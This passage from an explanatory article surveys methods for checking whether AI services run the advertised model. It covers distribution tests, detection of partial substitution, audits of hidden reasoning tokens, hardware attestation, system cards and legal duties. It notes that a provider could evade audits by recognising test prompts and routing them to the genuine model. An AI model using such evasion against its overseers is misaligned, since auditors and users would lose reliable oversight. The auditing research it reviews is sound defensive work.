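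Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If $P$ is the trusted copy's distribution of answers and $Q$ the service's, the distance between them is

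$$D(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

The subscripts show where the two answers come from. Suppose two answers from the service agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the trusted copy, but an answer from the service and one from the trusted copy agree at only 10. The distance is $12+12-20=4$. If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be about zero.

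The auditor can test whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two collections and recalculating the distance each time. If few shuffles produce a distance that large, the service is probably not running the advertised model in its original form.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that had been compressed or given a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). It detected nearly every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

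In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which developers send requests) that between them offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and some of Amazon's failed too. On one set of prompts, the answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each test cost less than a dollar.

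A failed test doesn't show that the provider used another model. Compression or different sampling settings can also change the answers, and the samples from Perplexity looked less varied than Meta's, which suggests a difference in settings. Nor does a failed test show that the answers were worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the research before publication.)

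The method also needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run Llama, but GPT-5 and Claude are available only through services. For those models, an outsider can compare today's answers with last month's, or a chat product's answers with those from an interface where developers choose the model by name. However, a chat product adds its own instructions to every request, and those could cause a difference.

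### When only a tenth of the answers change

A provider can replace the advertised model on some requests and use it on the rest. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers comes from a substitute $R$, the service's distribution is $Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$D(P,Q)=\varepsilon^2\,D(P,R).$$

When 10% of the answers come from the substitute, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be under complete substitution, or 0.04 instead of 4 in the example. The chance variation in the measured distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many. If 250 answers from each source would reveal a complete substitution, detecting a 10% substitution would take about 25,000 from each.

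The results of Cai and colleagues fit this calculation. They mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm on a service that used only the original model. This mixture was especially hard to detect because a compressed copy writes very much like the original.

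Partial substitution is easier to detect if the substitute sometimes writes something the advertised model almost never would. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such an answer a "tell". If a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,q}.$$

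With $q=0.5$, an auditor needs 6 requests for a 95% chance of detecting complete substitution. If only 10% of requests are substituted, the auditor needs 60, which is ten times as many rather than a hundred. But to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 60 requests, the advertised model must produce a tell less than once in 1,200 answers.

The IRIS method looks for tells by requesting random numbers or strings, because different models produce different patterns in response. In tests with 17 commercially available models, it typically needed about 64 requests to distinguish a 5% substitution from honest service, 32 for 10% and 16 for 20%, as the formula for tells predicts. These figures come from a diagnostic comparison. The version meant for real audits fixes its false-alarm rate in advance and needs more requests. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time,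 after the researchers had excluded the fifth of model pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose how random the output is, discourage repetition or add a standard instruction, usually without documenting it. IRIS found measurable differences within 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model. A customer who treated every difference as fraud would accuse many honest providers.

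Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that tolerates these differences. It runs each answer through a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each token is. Let $s_t$ be the surprise at token $t$, defined as minus the logarithm of the token's probability, and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the surprise that the model would expect there. The score for the whole answer is

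$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An answer that the model wrote itself should usually score near zero. A provider's settings shift the scores of all its answers together, so the test first adjusts the assumed temperature (how random the model's choices are) to bring the average score as close to zero as possible. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 answers scored that high. The researchers set that limit by running the model themselves in 18 legitimate configurations.

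The next table shows how often the test detected a 10% substitution. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Short | 73% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, one provider | Short | 33% | 62% |
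| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, same provider | Long | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 89% | 100% |

The test was best at detecting models from another company and worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one case it almost never detected the previous release, even when that release produced a quarter of the answers. An operator trying to save money without being noticed might well choose a closely related model.

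The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as ordinary and honest. One provider that openly added its own instructions to requests failed 79% of the tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, although nothing suggested it had used another model.

A rank-based test checks how each answer's probability ranks among many answers from the trusted copy. When Mei and colleagues required this test and the equality test to tolerate the same honest differences, neither detected any 10% substitutions with 200 requests. They work for TokenRhythm Technologies and adapted both competing tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

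### Why selectors are harder to test

All these calculations assume that the provider substitutes models at random, but a router chooses a model based on the request. If an outsider tests a chat product by asking for random digits, the router will probably classify every such request as easy and send it to the small model. The test may then correctly identify the small model without showing which model answers questions about overdoses.

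The choice of prompts matters more than the choice of statistic. In the hypothetical service with 100,000 requests a day, 600 safety-critical requests a day started going to the small model. An outsider whose prompts resembled the whole traffic would have to detect a change affecting 0.6% of answers. Under the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule, a test that needs 250 answers to detect a complete switch would need about seven million to detect this one. If the outsider sent only safety-critical prompts, 60% of the answers would come from the small model, and the test would need about 700.

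Those prompts should look like ordinary requests because, as Cai and colleagues warn, a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. They should also come from separate conversations. Later messages in a conversation can be routed the same way as the first, as happened with the misrouted Claude requests of 2025, so twenty messages in one conversation may reveal little more than a single message.

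Testing can also change how a system behaves. OpenAI's account-level checks respond to repeated risky-looking requests, so a researcher who sends a hundred of them from one account may trigger extra checks partway through. The later answers would then show how OpenAI treats a suspicious account rather than a new user. Spreading the requests over several accounts and randomising their order would make this easier to notice.

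A test of model identity can also miss a change in reasoning effort. IRIS leaves out such changes because they bring no extra profit to a company that charges by the token. That argument doesn't apply to a flat subscription, where less reasoning saves the company money. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, the model stayed the same, so even a perfect identity test would have missed the change.

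Outsiders can also compare agents' actions. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to an agent's choice of tools. It counts two choices as similar only if the agent picked the same option in the same test situation, so the distance depends on how often the agent picks each option. A lower effort setting might show up in such a test, since in the Claude Code logs the agent read fewer files before each edit. But an outsider couldn't tell from the test whether the cause was a different model, a smaller budget or a new instruction.

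### Counting hidden reasoning

Many companies charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't read. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a bill for one maths question sent to OpenAI's o4-mini. The bill lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning tokens, so the customer could check only the other 326.

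*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets an outside auditor check the total number of reasoning tokens without reading most of the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token, together with its block, into a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint. It calculates a hash of each fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, which it gives to the auditor. If the provider later changes any fingerprint, the final hash no longer matches.

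The auditor then asks for a random selection of fingerprints. For 2,000 reasoning tokens, the provider would pad the tree to 2,048 entries, and the auditor could check any one of them with 11 other hashes. By default, CoIn starts by checking 30% of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each, about 60 tokens here. If the provider wrote only 1,800 tokens and left 200 evenly spread entries empty, the auditor would have about a 0.2% chance of missing all the empty ones.

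A dishonest provider would fill the gaps with irrelevant text instead, which passes the hash check. CoIn therefore uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. In the researchers' experiments, it detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills, but only 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. Five independent checks at that rate would raise the chance of detection to 92%, but they would also produce more false alarms.

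CoIn works only if the provider cooperates. Wang and colleagues, who include some of CoIn's developers, point out that a provider controlling the whole process can choose what to expose, and that CoIn fails to catch repeated passages of reasoning. Their alternative, PALACE, estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the question and the visible answer. The provider must still release some examples with full reasoning to train PALACE, but doesn't have to help during an audit.

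In one comparison, 63.81% of PALACE's estimates were within 33% of the true number. For the o4-mini question, any estimate from about 1,760 to 3,490 would be that close. The estimates are too imprecise to challenge a single bill. Over thousands of requests the errors partly cancel out, so a large, consistent overcharge should be visible if the estimates aren't biased.

CoIn and PALACE are both designed to detect over-reported token counts, whereas under-allocation means the model generates too few tokens. CoIn could still help by making it harder for a provider to claim 5,000 tokens of reasoning after producing 500. PALACE could flag an unusually short run by comparing it with the model's past behaviour on similar questions. But if the model has always reasoned too little about drug interactions, PALACE will treat short runs on that topic as normal.

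If companies displayed an honest count of reasoning tokens, users could detect some changes themselves. When OpenAI accidentally shortened ChatGPT's Extended setting in January 2026, users could have compared the counts for the same questions before and after the change. The count would not have revealed the Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning.

### What a proof of computation can show

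With more cooperation from the provider, an auditor can check individual answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of a model's overall output distribution with verification that uses a shared random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. An auditor who knows the seed can run the advertised model on the same request and see whether it makes nearly the same choices. This makes it much harder for a provider to hide that it used a different model on only 10% of requests, because each substituted answer can fail the check on its own.

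Trusted hardware lets an auditor check a system without repeating its computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. It can produce a signed statement of which software and model weights it has loaded. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company, and needs a published fingerprint of the genuine model to compare with the statement.

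The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia processor, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. Their test doesn't measure the slowdown for a much larger model spread over many processors.

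Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust special hardware, but they take far more computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, so proving a 500-token answer at that speed would take two weeks.

A hardware certificate can show which model answered a request, but not whether the large model should have answered instead. Suppose a parent asks whether a child has taken a dangerous number of tablets, and a router sends the question to the small model. The hardware could issue a valid certificate naming the small model, its exact version and the number of tokens it wrote. Even if all of those details are true, the answer could still be one of the 8% that the small model gets wrong in the invented service.

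An operator could also run the selector inside the protected area. The certificate could then show that a particular version of the selector received this request and chose the small model, with no manual override. This would let an outsider check conformity, which they can't otherwise do. To judge the design, they would still need a shadow run to see how the large model would have answered.

### What a system card tests

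Companies publish safety results in system cards, usually for one model at a time. The jailbreak rates for GPT-5, for example, came from testing its two models separately. To judge how safe the product is, a reader also needs to know the share of requests that each model receives and the effort setting used in each test.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows that two models from the same generation, with nearly the same name, can behave very differently. OpenAI asked several models multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. A user told only that "GPT-5.2" had taken over wouldn't know which of these behaviors to expect.

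OpenAI sensibly counts those refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. Similarly, in a professional hacking test, it gave each model 16 attempts per challenge and reported a score based on 12 attempts, only one of which had to succeed.

A score that counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds estimates what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is a poor way to detect a reduced computation budget. Suppose lower effort cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 40% to 20%. A developer who runs the model once per task would see its success rate halve, but the chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts would only drop from 99.8% to 93%. OpenAI's test on known web vulnerabilities is closer to ordinary use because it measures success on a single attempt.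 GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on that test, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

OpenAI also warns in the card that its conversational safety tests don't reflect the risks of a model built for coding. For those risks, it created a separate test of whether the model avoids destructive actions and preserves a user's edits. That test would be worth repeating at every effort level, because an agent that reads less before acting has less chance to notice work it is about to overwrite.

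Readers can sometimes combine separate results into a rough estimate for the whole system. Suppose OpenAI's monitor moved 70% of the simulated network attacks, roughly its estimated catch rate, from GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed 10 of 11, to the older model, which completed 7. The combined success rate would be

$$0.3\times\tfrac{10}{11}+0.7\times\tfrac{7}{11}\approx 72\%,$$

compared with 91% without the switch. But a real attack involves many requests, and OpenAI can also block requests or suspend accounts, so the true figure could be very different. A better test would run complete attacks through the public product, with its monitor and fallback switched on, and report how many succeeded.

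A company could publish the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals for each effort level, each fallback model, and the whole product without revealing its detection rules. Readers could also use the whole-product rates to check whether the selector did better than assigning the same requests at random.

### What a legal duty would have to cover

A law can give outsiders access that statistical tests can't, but general duties to keep logs, monitor a product or commission an audit could easily fail to cover the selector. For example, a company might satisfy a logging duty by storing each request, its answer and the time. An inspector could then grade the answers, but would also need the selector's version and scores to reconstruct how it chose the amount of computation.

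Whether a duty to monitor a product after release reveals problems also depends on what the company has to measure. In the invented service, the overall failure rate barely changed, so a company that reported only that rate would have met the duty without finding anything alarming. The rule would have to require separate results for safety-critical requests, and someone outside the company should help decide which requests those are.

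An audit of whether a company follows its own safety policy mostly checks conformity. A company can therefore pass with a badly designed router if its policy allows one, unless the law also lets the auditor order shadow runs.

Rules that apply to individual models also miss changes to how a system chooses among them. A router may be a small classifier that could never cause serious harm by itself, and each model it chooses from may have passed its own tests. Changing the router's threshold alters none of those models, so a duty to retest after a model update would not apply. To cover such changes, the law would have to treat a change in the selector, its cost weight or a default effort level as a change to the product.
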